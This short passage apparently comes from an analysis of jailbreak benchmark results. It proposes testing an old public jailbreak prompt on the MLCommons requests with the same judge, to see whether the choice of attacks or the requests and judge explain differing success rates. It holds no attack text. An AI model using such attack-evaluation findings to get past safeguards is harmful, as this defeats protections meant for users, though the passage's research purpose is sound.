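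Nobody seems to have tried the old public prompt on the MLCommons requests and scored the answers with the same judge. If the success rate stayed near 100%, the choice of attacks would explain most of the disagreement. If it fell sharply, the requests or the judge would matter more.
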